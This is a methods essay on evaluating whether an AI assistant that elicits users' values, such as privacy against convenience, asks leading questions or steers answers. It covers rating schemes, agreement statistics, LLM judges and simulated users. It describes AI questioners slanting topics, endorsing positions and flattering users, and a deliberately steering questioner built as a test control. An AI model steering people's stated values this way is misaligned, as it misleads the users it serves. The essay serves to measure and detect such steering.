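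Defining a leading question as one that "suggests which answer is expected" leaves raters a lot to decide. *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022) lists three features to look for. *Introduced content* means words that the interviewee hasn't used. A *presupposition* takes for granted either a situation or a link between two things. For example, "What did you do then?" assumes that the person did something, and "How did that make you feel?" assumes that the event caused a feeling. *Evaluation* means that the interviewer gives an opinion or casts doubt, as in "Exactly right!" or "Really, nothing's changed?"

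The familiar advice to ask open questions is not a reliable guide to these features. "Is there anything else about that?" invites a yes or no but doesn't push the person toward a particular answer. But a textbook interview about anger contains the open question "What is this feeling like, that you have to let something out?" The interviewee replied that she felt "like it has to come out", and Cairns-Lee and colleagues doubt that the idea was hers.

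They write mainly for researchers who study personal experience, and a ban on introduced content is too strict for value elicitation. Asking Mara to weigh privacy against convenience introduces both words, but a questioner that never mentions a trade-off can't elicit her view of it. Their scheme does allow questions that introduce the interview's topic and little else. An evaluator can extend this allowance by listing in advance the topics and options the questioner may raise and the words it may use for them.

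Raters also need rulings on borderline cases. The ones below are invented and open to argument, but all raters should have the same ones.

| Question to Mara | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What bothers you about the shops?" | Not leading if "bother" was her word | It adds nothing to what she said |
| "What worries you about sharing your location?" | Leading, if she has mentioned no worry | It is open but assumes a worry |
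| "Do you share your location with shops?" | Not leading | Shops are on the agreed list of topics |
| "Do you ever regret sharing it?" | Leading | It introduces regret, and "ever" makes "no" hard to say |
| "That makes sense. And with friends?" | Label the comment and the question separately | Only the comment evaluates her answer |

Rating rules probably work better when they include examples from real transcripts. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which classifies how language models behave when a user pushes them, gave two sets of rules to the same six LLM coders. With rules written before the codebook, the coders' agreement with the author's labels was 0.68 to 0.81 on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. With the finished codebook, which included examples from transcripts, agreement was 0.84 to 0.91 on other transcripts. Using the author's labels as the standard may have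 favoured the codebook.

### A yes-or-no label or a graded scale

The "cleanness rating" of Cairns-Lee and colleagues sorts everything an interviewer says into six categories:

- *classically clean*: a question made only of the interviewee's content and near-universal ideas, such as what happened next
- *clean repeat*: an accurate recap of the interviewee's words
- *contextually clean*: a question that introduces the topic, or stays within the logic of what the interviewee has described
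- *mildly leading*: a question or statement that implies an answer, although the reply gives no sign that the interviewee followed it
- *strongly leading*: one that strongly implies an answer, where a reply that follows the lead leaves its authorship in doubt
- *other*: remarks such as "okay", or about the interview itself.

Whether a question rates as mildly or strongly leading therefore depends partly on the reply. The question about "most people who think about it" would probably rate as strongly leading with Mara, who went along with it, and as mildly leading with Tomas, who didn't. This is sensible for a researcher deciding which answers to trust, but it works less well for grading the questioner, because the same questions would get worse ratings with more agreeable respondents.

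A single yes-or-no label is easier to count, but it relies entirely on the hardest distinction. Cairns-Lee et al. found the "classically clean", "clean repeat" and "other" categories fairly easy to recognise, and consulted colleagues about doubtful cases among the remaining three. A workable compromise is to give each question three yes-or-no labels, for introduced content, presupposition and evaluation, and to grade severity from the wording alone. When raters disagree, the evaluator can then see which feature they understand differently.

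### How much of the conversation raters see

Raters need the earlier turns to tell who first used a word such as "bother", so it is best to give them the whole transcript up to the question. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) studied interviews about how people choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Of 146 follow-up questions, 144 made sense with no more than four preceding turns, but tracing a word to the person who first used it can require more. In the interview that Anugraha and colleagues printed, for example, the interviewer seemed to have introduced the phrase "stress test", but it might have come up earlier.

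A rater who knows that Mara answered "I suppose so" will be tempted to call the question leading, so the first round of labelling should hide her answer. In a second round, raters can see the answer and use it to separate mild from strong cases on the cleanness scale.

### Measuring agreement

Two or three people should label the same items independently, and the evaluator should measure their agreement before they discuss the labels. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, agreement among the human coders was 0.46 at first and 0.79 after one person ruled on the disputed labels. The paper notes that the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were. Zhang and colleagues settled every disagreement by discussion and did not calculate an agreement coefficient. That is defensible for a description of 15 conversations, but readers can't tell how closely a new pair of raters would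 agree.

The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure, because two raters who call nearly everything "not leading" will match most of the time whatever they think of the difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Suppose two raters label 20 of the assistant's questions. They agree that two are leading and 16 are not, and they disagree about two, so D_o is 2/20, or 0.10. Together they have given 40 labels, six of them "leading" and 34 "not leading". D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those 40 differ:

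$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 6 \times 34}{40 \times 39} = 0.26, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.26} = 0.62.$$

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they label at random. The same two disagreements produce very different alphas depending on how common leading questions are.

| Both say leading | Both say not leading | Disagree | Matching labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 0.81 |
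| 2 | 16 | 2 | 90% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% | −0.03 |

*Police–suspect interactions and confession rates* reports a case like the bottom row, in which coders of police interrogations agreed 96.3% of the time about whether officers were provoking emotion, but alpha was 0.00. The paper treats alpha as misleading in such cases because the many zeros lower it. The sample may instead have held too few cases to show whether the coders could recognise the technique. An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding suspected leading questions to the sample used to measure agreement, as long as nobody then uses that sample to estimate how common leading questions are. With a graded scale, alpha can also give more weight to a disagreement between "clean" and "strongly leading" than to one between "mildly leading" and "strongly leading".

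Much of the practical experience comes from forensic interviews with children, where a suggestive question can put a false detail into a child's account. Coders of these interviews can reach high agreement. In *And Then He Hit Me*, a study of interviews with preschool children, two coders trained on separate transcripts until they agreed 90% of the time, then reached a kappa of 0.89 on interviewers' prompts. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* reports 0.85 on 6,653 questions, for a scheme whose "leading" category covers tag questions and statements posed as questions.

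Other teams reported lower agreement between coders. In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, agreement was 0.63 on 1,475 questions labelled by an extra coder who didn't know the participants' conditions. *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* reports 0.70 for a scheme with 14 question types. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* also reports 0.70, but for the simpler split between recommended and non-recommended questions, and from a single interview of 108 questions.

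Most of these figures cover all types of question together, so agreement on easy questions such as "Tell me what happened" can keep them high even when coders disagree about suggestive ones. The forensic task is also more clear-cut in one respect, because a coder can check whether the child had already mentioned a detail, whereas a rater of Mara's transcript has to judge whether "protect your location" leans towards privacy.

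### Testing an LLM judge against people

InterviewReportCard, the set of measures that Ivey and colleagues released for AI interviewers, includes the closest thing to a ready-made judge. The judge receives a ten-turn excerpt with the interviewer's utterances numbered and labels each utterance as leading or not. To validate the judge, three people with experience in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts, half from interviews with people and half from interviews with simulated participants. Alpha was 0.68 among the three raters and 0.70 between their median rating and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

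Krippendorff usually advises relying on values of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Some fields are more lenient, and the police study accepted 0.60. A value of 0.68 is just above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. It is probably enough to support a claim that one questioner leads more than another, if the gap is large and there are many interviews, but it isn't enough to judge whether a single question is leading.

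The judge's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it is better than a human rater, either. The median of three people's ratings is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people. *Conduct Under Pressure* applies this kind of standard to its machine coders.

Alpha also doesn't show whether a judge flags too many questions or too few. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are leading. One judge finds 60 of them and wrongly flags five others. A second judge finds 95 and wrongly flags 60 others. Measured against the correct labels, both have an alpha of about 0.70, but the first counts 65 leading questions and the second counts 155. To correct a judge's count, an evaluator needs its *sensitivity*, the share of leading questions it flags, and its *specificity*, the share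 of other questions it correctly leaves unflagged. Ivey and colleagues don't publish either figure.

Their judge also sees the participants' replies. The instructions for a companion measure, which counts unclear questions, tell the model to evaluate the question's wording and not the response. The instructions for leading questions don't say this, so a reply such as "I suppose so" may affect the label. The interviews were about weight, Asian American identity and AI at work, so anyone using the judge on questions about values should first have people label a sample of those questions.

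A judge that never flags a rare mistake will still agree with a human rater most of the time. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether each of 30 interview questions showed each of 14 mistakes, none of which was asking a leading question. Its 420 answers matched those of one human analyst 81.0% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.61. The analyst found five questions that didn't suit the interviewee's profile and GPT-4o found none, but they still agreed 83.3% of the time because both passed the other 25. GPT-4o caught one of the seven questions the analyst flagged for jargon, and agreement was 80%. Current models may well do better at catching these mistakes.

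The choice of model and the wording of the instructions can matter too. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared LLM ratings of interviewees' answers with the median of human ratings on 100 excerpts. Average agreement (alpha) was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two variations of the instructions gave 0.71 and 0.67. These differences are modest and come from a different task, but running the same check on leading questions takes little work once the human labels exist.

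### When leading questions are rare

Careful interviewers ask few leading questions. Cairns-Lee and colleagues cite a review which found that experienced practitioners of their method were leading in about 10% of what they said. *Origin and development of the cleanness rating* describes an early analysis in which less than 1% of 242 questions were leading, counting only those that led through their content. When leading questions are this rare, even a good judge has trouble identifying them reliably.

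Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions are leading, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not leading | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 88 questions, of which only 40, or 46%, are leading. Suppose the developers then improve the questioner until only ten questions in 1,000 are leading. The judge catches eight of those and wrongly flags about 50 others, for a total of about 58. Its count has fallen by only a third, even though the number of leading questions has fallen by 80%.

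If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the evaluator can recover the true rate r from the share of questions flagged, f:

$$r = \frac{f - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity})} = \frac{0.0875 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.05.$$

The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 93%, the same 87.5 flags would imply a true rate of 2.4%, less than half the earlier estimate. A judge may also raise more false alarms with one questioner's style than with another's, so each questioner needs its own check. People can read every flagged question and a random sample of the rest. In this example, a sample of 100 unflagged questions would contain about one missed leading question, which is too few to estimate reliably how many the judge misses.

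Even an accurate count of leading questions needs a baseline for comparison. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) hand-coded every departure from the interview guidelines and found an average of 72 per AI interview and 64 per human interview. The difference means little with only five AI interviews and six human ones, and the kinds of error differed. Studies of leading questions should likewise compare the model with human interviewers working from the same guide, and should count each feature separately.

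### Slant across the whole conversation

A questioner can pass all of these checks and still be biased. It may choose most of its topics from one side, follow up on some answers and ignore others, praise the answers it favours, or write a summary that omits some of what the person said. To count these patterns, raters also have to label which side each question and answer concerns. The figures below are invented.

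| Pattern | What to count | Mara's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven topics | Questions about each side's considerations | Nine about privacy risks, three about time saved |
| Selective follow-up | Share of answers on each side that the questioner pursued | Five of seven for privacy, one of five for convenience |
| Praise for some answers | Share of answers on each side that the questioner endorsed | Four of seven for privacy, none of five for convenience |
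| Slanted summary | Share of the person's reasons on each side that the summary keeps, and any it adds | All four for privacy, one of three for convenience, none added |

Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising someone's contribution from endorsing a position that the person hasn't settled on. Their interviewer told a student "Those are great examples", which is ordinary encouragement, then said that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", which supplied an opinion. It often did both in one turn. The InterviewReportCard measure of support and rapport would not separate the two, because it counts encouraging remarks without recording what they encourage. Raters should mark endorsements of a position and report the rate for each side as well as the gap between the rates, because a questioner that endorses everybody shows no gap.

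A single transcript can have too few follow-ups to give a meaningful rate. In 15 interviews, Zhang and colleagues found only 21 questions that asked for more depth, or 1.4 per interview. Comparing follow-up rates therefore requires pooling many transcripts. Pooling also helps distinguish the questioner's slant from the person's own interests. If Mara keeps returning to privacy, a good interviewer will ask more about it, and her transcript will look lopsided for a good reason. If the questioner also pursues privacy with people who care mostly about convenience, the slant probably comes from the questioner.

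A language model can label topics, with some error. Ivey and colleagues compared the topics that their judge found in each excerpt with the topics that people found. On average, 69% of the topics found by either were found by both. Anugraha and colleagues used a judge to score how well an interview had covered each topic, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with those of experts. A difference of nine questions to three would probably still be detectable despite errors of that size, but a difference of seven to five might not.

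### When the judge shares the questioner's assumptions

Suppose the questioner and the judge learned from similar text, and both treat privacy as the thoughtful person's choice. "What would help you protect your data?" may then look neutral to both. The judge will miss questions that lean towards privacy and flag those that lean the other way, so its count will make the questioner look fairer than it is. Using a judge from another company may reduce this risk. Ivey and colleagues used a Google model to judge interviewers that ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

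A second judge from a different model family provides a further check. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* used one for a related task, deciding whether a transcript contained evidence about a person's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 5.5 and a model from another family agreed on 81.5% of 782 decisions (alpha = 0.63), and the paper recalculated its main results with the second model's labels. Recalculating the results this way shows whether a conclusion depends on one model, but models from different companies may still share a blind spot.

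Swapping the sides is a more direct test. The evaluator writes a mirror image of each of 100 leading questions. In the mirror image of the question to Mara, "most people who think about it" care more about saving a few minutes than about their privacy. A judge without a slant should flag both versions about equally often. If it flags 85 of the questions leaning towards convenience and only 60 of those leaning towards privacy, its counts will understate any push towards privacy. People should check the pairs first, because some won't be true mirror images and one version may be more plausible than the other.

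Human raters can also share the judge's assumptions. Three raters who all worry about data brokers may agree with one another and with the judge, yet all miss the same leading questions. The evaluator should recruit some raters who share Tomas's view and some who hold the opposite view, then compare the judge with each group separately. If the judge's alpha is 0.75 with the raters who worry about privacy and 0.50 with those who share Tomas's view, a pooled alpha would hide the difference.

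## Testing with simulated users whose values are known

Raters can't settle disagreements about Mara's transcript because none of them knows what she wanted before the conversation began. An evaluator can avoid this problem by replacing her with a simulated user, a program that answers in a person's place, and writing a planted value profile for it beforehand. The questioner interviews the simulated user without seeing that profile, then writes its own profile of the user's values. The evaluator compares the two and can count any difference as an error.

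Trainers of forensic interviewers already use avatars, computerised children whose memories the designers wrote. In *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing*, each avatar has nine relevant and nine neutral details in memory. An operator classifies each question the trainee asks, and the software picks a reply with probabilities based on research with real children. In *A Combination of Outcome and Process Feedback Enhances Performance in Simulations*, half the avatars remember abuse and half don't, so a trainee who always suspects abuse will be wrong half the time. In *AI avatar tells you what happened*, an avatar gives no answer when asked about something it doesn't remember, but if the trainee repeats the question, there is a fixed chance that it will say yes. Because the avatar's memories are known, the trainer can prove that the trainee has produced a false detail.

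A test of value elicitation needs the same parts: known content, cases on both sides, and a rule for giving in.

### Writing the profile

The quickest method is to tell a language model what to value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) prints several such instructions, one of which rates a value's importance to the person from 1 to 6. A rating is enough for a single value, but a simulated Mara with a 6 for both privacy and convenience could trade them off in any way. Her profile has to state the trade-off (4 on the seven-point scale) and some of the decisions behind it, such as yes to the map and no to most shops. The model shouldn't have to infer her position from her age or personality. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the demographic and personality data of 391 British participants,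 and none could reproduce those people's initial opinions.

A more exact profile is a list of numbers. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which models people's choices about moral dilemmas and films, gives each synthetic participant weights on ten dimensions. Two or three weights are positive or negative with a magnitude between 1.5 and 3.0, and the rest are zero. The participant chooses between options using these weights, plus some random noise. The participant's preferences are therefore indisputable, but the evaluator still needs a language model to put them into words in response to open questions.

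The designer also has to decide how the simulated user answers questions its profile doesn't cover. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), it says "I don't know". Real people often make up an opinion instead, as Schuman and Presser found when they asked about an obscure trade bill, and those improvised opinions are probably the easiest to lead. *Beyond expert users* (2026) comes a little closer to real behavior with a simulated shopper that at first knows only some features of the item it wants. The agent's questions and explanations make the shopper aware of up to five more per turn. But the wanted item never changes, so questions can uncover the shopper's preferences but not alter them.

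Before any interviews, the evaluator should check that the simulated user answers from its profile. *AcCoRD* (2026) applies eight tests to its simulated users' replies, including whether each preference they state matches their instructions. Another option is a standard questionnaire. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks how much a series of described people resemble the respondent. A questionnaire shouldn't be the only check, because a model's answers to it can differ from what the model says in conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that different values shifted in their questionnaire answers than in the text they generated.

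### Balance, secrecy and held-out choices

The simplest way to balance the profiles is to create twins, two simulated users who share a name, age, job and way of speaking but have planted positions of 2 and 6. Twins also guard against an interviewer guessing values from a user's background, since the same guess can't be right for both. The interviewers that Ivey and colleagues tested received each human participant's demographic details before the interview. That is reasonable in a study of weight management, but in a test of value elicitation, an interviewer could use someone's age to guess how they feel about data brokers.

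Simulated users can also reveal their profiles without being asked. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and cooperated through the agent's mistakes. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best models. A questioner tested on such users looks skilled because it hardly has to ask anything. Ivey and colleagues instruct their simulated participants not to volunteer background or quote their stored memories, a precaution worth copying.

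The evaluator should hold back some concrete choices for scoring, such as whether to let a supermarket track your phone for a 5% discount. The simulated user makes these choices in a fresh session without the interview, and the score is the share of them that the recovered profile predicts. *From Weights to Words* uses held-out choices in this way. Scoring on these choices reveals when a questioner correctly reports a 4 but misses that Mara treats shops differently from maps. A second copy of the simulated user can make the same choices with the interview still in its context. Any difference between the two copies' choices shows that the interview is still affecting the second copy's decisions.

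### Setting how easily the user yields

The evaluator needs a rule for how much a leading question moves the answer. One simple version is

$$a = v + s(g - v),$$

where v is the planted position, g is the answer that the question suggests, a is the answer given, and s is the suggestibility setting, from 0 to 1. If Mara's position is 4 and the question suggests 6, she answers 4.5 when s is 0.25 and 6 when s is 1.

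It is useful to include a run with s at 0. The questions then can't shift the answers, so any errors in the recovered profile come from what the questioner failed to ask or recorded wrongly. Errors that appear only when s is above 0 come from distorted answers. The rule simulates only answer distortion. To simulate preference change, the designer would also have to update v after each question, and whether the change outlasted the dialogue would again depend on how the designer wrote the program.

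To apply the rule, the program has to recognise leading questions, which raises the same difficulties as rating transcripts. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested a simulated witness in 300 cases, each time putting five forms of a question to identical copies of the same session. The witness's replies to clarifying questions were on average 70 words longer than those to leading ones. This is a good way to check whether a simulated user responds to the form of a question at all. But the leading version began with "Would you agree" so that the simulator's built-in classifier would recognise it. The classifier might miss a leading question that has no such marker, such as "What worries you about sharing your location?"

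Instructions about other traits can also change how suggestible a simulated participant is. In InterviewPlayground, the simulation environment of Ivey and colleagues, participants with poor memory are told to often accept details that a question presupposes, while those with high knowledge are told to correct false premises. Both instructions are plausible, but studies of steering should set the tendency to yield separately from memory and knowledge, because otherwise forgetful participants will look easily led.

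Many designers set no rule for how a simulated user should react to a question's wording, and the language model may then not react to it at all. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't respond as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) summarises a test on moral judgements in which people adjusted their ratings to the new meaning, while the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. A simulated user that treats "forbid" and "not allow" as interchangeable can't reveal the difference in answers that pollsters have measured between the two wordings since 1940.

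### Reading the errors

Suppose a test uses equal numbers of simulated users planted at 2 and at 6, on the scale where 7 means always putting privacy first. For user i, let v be the planted position and r the recovered one. Three averages describe the errors:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - v_i), \qquad \text{size} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i - v_i|,$$

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(v_i - 4)\,(r_i - v_i).$$

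Here sgn is +1 for users planted on the privacy side and −1 for those on the convenience side, so exaggeration is positive when the recovered profiles are more extreme than the planted ones. The four invented questioners below are each off by one point on average.

| Questioner | Planted 2, recovered as | Planted 6, recovered as | Size | Lean | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours privacy | 3 | 7 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
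| Careless | 1 or 3, equally often | 5 or 7, equally often | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everyone | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Plays everything down | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The lean identifies the questioner that favours privacy, and the exaggeration identifies the one that agrees with everyone. The careless questioner is inaccurate but shows neither bias. The lean is reliable only if the users' planted values are balanced between privacy and convenience. If four-fifths of the users had been planted at 6, the questioner that plays everything down would have had a lean of −0.6 and wrongly appeared to favour convenience.

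A simulated user's errors can be large even when they nearly cancel out on average. Pohl and colleagues compared people's real opinions after reading Reddit comments with the opinions that models simulated for them. They gave each model the person's actual starting opinion. On a five-point scale, GPT-5-Mini's average error was only 0.01 when positive and negative errors were allowed to cancel out, but 0.82 when the sign was ignored.

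### A neutral questionnaire and a positive control

A lean in the recovered profiles may come from the simulated users. The model that plays them could have its own view of privacy, or it could drift towards the middle, as five-point answers did in Pohl and colleagues' study. Every simulated user should also complete a neutral questionnaire in a fresh session, with the same wording for everyone and the options in random order. If the questionnaire recovers the twins' positions as 2.6 and 6.0, the simulation already leans towards privacy by 0.3. If the assistant then recovers them as 3.4 and 6.6, the total lean is 1.0, of which only 0.7 can be attributed to the assistant.

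The test also needs a positive control, a questioner built to steer. It should have two versions, one that pushes towards privacy and one that pushes towards convenience, because simulated users can be much easier to move in one direction. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports this asymmetry in simulated persuasion dialogues. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the belief that felons should regain the right to vote, one simulated person moved from 0.01 to 0.93. Another, who heard the opposite case, began at 0.99 and stayed there. A value test run on those users would catch a questioner that steered towards restoring the vote but miss one that steered against it.

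Moore and colleagues also tested a persuader that only repeated, in one sentence, that the proposition was true or false. Two kinds of simulated person that relied on a language model changed their beliefs more in response to this than to arguments from GPT-5. In one case about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the simulated belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while the repeated sentence moved it to 0.92. An evaluator can similarly add a questioner that states a preference before each neutral question. If simulated users yield more to this questioner than to skilful leading questions, the test is measuring how readily they obey text in the prompt.

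### What InterviewPlayground validated

Few teams have checked simulated interviews against real ones as carefully as Ivey and colleagues. They reviewed the literature on interviewing, found 20 characteristics of participants that affect an interview, and merged most of them into the six traits they simulate:

- *knowledge*: experience of the topic
- *understanding*: ability to interpret the questions and the purpose of the interview
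- *reflexivity*: ability to analyse oneself
- *memory*: accuracy of recall
- *verbosity*: length of answers
- *disclosure*: willingness to share sensitive information.

Each simulated participant has a short persona and a low, medium or high level of each trait. A language model writes 200 memories for the participant, 194 about ordinary life and six covering findings from a published interview study on the topic. When the interviewer asks something, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with random noise that depends on how good the participant's memory is, and a language model turns them into a reply. Hostile and cognitively impaired participants are left for future work.

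To validate the environment, Ivey and colleagues ran five existing AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. Each pairing of interviewer and topic was a separate study with 30 people, for a total of 15 studies and 450 participants. The same interviewers then questioned 30 simulated participants per topic. For each of 12 measures, the team correlated the 15 human averages with the 15 simulated ones, and the mean correlation was 0.86. They repeated the simulated studies with other models playing the participants, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

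| Measure | Correlation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as participant | With the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Support and rapport | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Coverage of the interview guide | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Volume of relevant answers | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Participants' overall experience | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Participants' comfort | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean of all 12 measures | 0.86 | 0.62 |

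The correlation of 0.98 for leading questions is encouraging, and its 95% confidence interval is narrow (0.93 to 0.99) even with only 15 pairs of studies. But the smallest model did almost as well on that measure while failing completely to predict how much relevant material people would provide. This is probably because the tendency to ask leading questions belongs to the interviewer and appears whoever is answering. A simulation can therefore reveal that tendency cheaply, but the high correlation is weak evidence that the simulated people are lifelike. The correlation would also still be 0.98 if every interviewer asked twice as many leading questions in simulation, so it doesn't show that the simulated rates match the real ones.

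Ivey and colleagues finalised the design before the comparison, except that they used the human participants' survey answers to set the mix of traits among simulated participants. The simulation therefore relied on a little of the data from the studies it was predicting. An evaluator who moves to a new topic would need a similar survey.

InterviewPlayground was validated for interviewer behaviour and response quality, and more weakly for participants' experience. None of the 12 measures records what a participant preferred before or after the interview, so the 0.86 figure is no evidence that simulated people change their minds, or their answers, as real people do. Three experts rated the simulated participants about as realistic as the human ones (3.51 against 3.34 out of 4), but that isn't evidence of this either, since someone can sound realistic and still give in too easily. An evaluator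 could replace the six topical memories with ones that express a planted trade-off, but this new use would need its own comparison with people.

The human participants mostly hid their discomfort from the interviewer, but the simulated ones tended to object aloud, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer then moved on. This difference matters a great deal for steering, because a simulated Mara who objects to a loaded question may end that line of questioning, while the real Mara says "I suppose so" and the assistant asks her another.

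### Who decides how far a simulated user moves

With an explicit suggestibility setting s, the designer decides the size of the shift. The children's avatars have a better basis for their settings. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* explains that their probabilities come from experiments in which researchers could check whether real children's answers were accurate. Nobody can check an adult's answer about privacy that way, so s has no comparable source.

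Without an explicit setting, the size of the shift depends on how agreeable the model is. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each pair, the poster had credited only one reply with changing their view, so posters were persuaded by exactly half the replies. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 was persuaded by about 33% of the replies and a small Gemini 2.5 model by about 80%. Replacing GLM-4.7 with the Gemini model would therefore more than double the apparent influence of the same arguments.

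Agreement between the models and the posters, corrected for chance, was between 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored highest, so newer models haven't solved the problem. The scores may understate agreement, though, because posters may not have read some of the replies they didn't credit. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it seems that they match people. All eight models were harder to persuade when told to predict the poster's reaction as an observer than when told to play the poster. Evaluators should choose these instructions before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily keep adjusting them until the shift looked right.

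*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of individual people with their simulated counterparts. In 2025, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. GPT-4o then went through the same experiment playing each person, based on their demographics, a description of how they wanted AI to behave and their own account of their values.

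Simulated and human rankings put the four chatbots in almost the same overall order, and the strengths estimated from them had a correlation of 0.98. The simulation did badly for individuals, picking the person's favourite 32% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Its agreement with the person's full ranking was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.22 when the simulated user judged the real person's conversations instead of holding its own. People's own ratings and rankings agreed at 0.57, so human inconsistency explains only part of the gap. The apparent advantage of a planted profile is that it supplies a definite answer. That advantage is weakest for individuals, who are the subject of value elicitation, because the answer may not be one that any real person with that profile would give.

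Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score how users behaved, from 1 to 10.

| Behaviour | Real people | Simulated counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing too readily with the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Volunteering personal values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Writing naturally | 7.28 | 2.27 |

All these differences make a questioner's job easier. A simulated user that agrees too readily will also exaggerate the effect of a leading question, and one that recites its profile will hide a questioner's failure to ask. Simulated users also favoured the first chatbot, ranking it best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%, while people ranked the first best in 24% and the last in 29%. In a value test, the option listed first would probably get a similar advantage, so the order needs randomising in both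 the questionnaire and the held-out choices.

Flattery also developed differently in the simulated conversations. With real people, flattery from either side predicted slightly more flattery from the other in the next turn. With simulated people, the chatbot became less flattering after the user had flattered it. A simulation could therefore fail to show a questioner and a person gradually talking each other into a shared position, even though each simulated answer was too agreeable. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues call their method relatively naive, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap when it compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks. Combining pairs of simulators that behaved differently narrowed the gap.

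Simulated users sometimes move less than people do, so an evaluator can't treat the simulated shift as an upper limit. The models in Pohl and colleagues' study changed their opinions more often than people did, but by less when they did change. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their human participants barely moved during a persuasion dialogue, and that the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back. If that holds for leading questions, setting s to 0 for half the simulated users and 0.5 for the others would be more realistic than giving everyone 0.25. The average shift would be the same, but a developer would need the uneven values to see what happens to the people who give in.

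### Questions a simulation can answer

Simulation is good at finding the questioner's faults. It can show how often the questioner leads, whether it leads one twin more than the other, which topics it never raises, and whether its summary matches the simulated user's answers when those answers haven't changed. Developers can cheaply repeat the same test on every new version without exposing people to a questioner that steers. They can also check whether their measurements would detect steering, which is best done before recruiting people.

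An evaluator can compare two questioners, but should run both at several suggestibility settings and with more than one kind of simulated user. If Mara's assistant leans further towards privacy than its rival every time, it is reasonable to conclude that it pushes harder. If the order changes, the result depends on the simulator. The order did change when Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, five recent language models and the one that only repeated its sentence. The repeated sentence came second against simulated people that were simply language models, and first when those models also received a description of how the person's beliefs were connected. It came last against a third kind of simulated person, which stored the beliefs as linked probabilities and updated them by a fixed rule.

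The third kind seems more human, but the evidence is still limited. A language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the plain simulation's. When Moore and colleagues tried to reproduce particular people's belief changes, the two simulations had nearly identical average errors, 0.143 and 0.145.

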